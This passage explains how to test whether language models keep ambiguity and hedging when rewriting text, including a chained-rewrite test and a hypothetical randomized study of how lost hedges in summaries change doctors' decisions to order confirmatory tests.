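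One test has a model rewrite 50 ambiguous sentences, each once alone and once with a clue that settles its meaning. Without the clue, a rewrite passes if readers who see only the rewrite can find both meanings, or if it includes a note explaining them. With the clue, it passes if it gives only the correct meaning. A model that scores 15 out of 50 without the clue and 45 with it can interpret most of the sentences correctly but usually removes the ambiguity when there is no clue. A model that always lists both meanings would score 50 without the clue and 0 with it, so the test needs both versions.

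In a chained test, the model rewrites its own output five times, and readers compare each version with the original source. If each step preserves 85% of the hedges it receives, 44% remain after the fifth. People should do the same task with the same instructions, since they may lose hedges at a similar rate.

**Readers' decisions.** Researchers randomly assign 300 doctors to three equal groups, which read either the original reports, the model's summaries, or the same summaries with the missing hedges restored. Each doctor estimates the probability of the diagnosis and decides whether to order a confirmatory test.

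Suppose there are 100 doctors in each group, and 80 order the test after reading the original, 55 after reading the summary and 77 after reading the corrected summary. The difference of 22 percentage points between the last two groups, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 35, is the effect of the lost hedges alone. If all three groups had ordered the test equally often, the lost hedges would still be errors, but there would be little evidence that they affected this decision.
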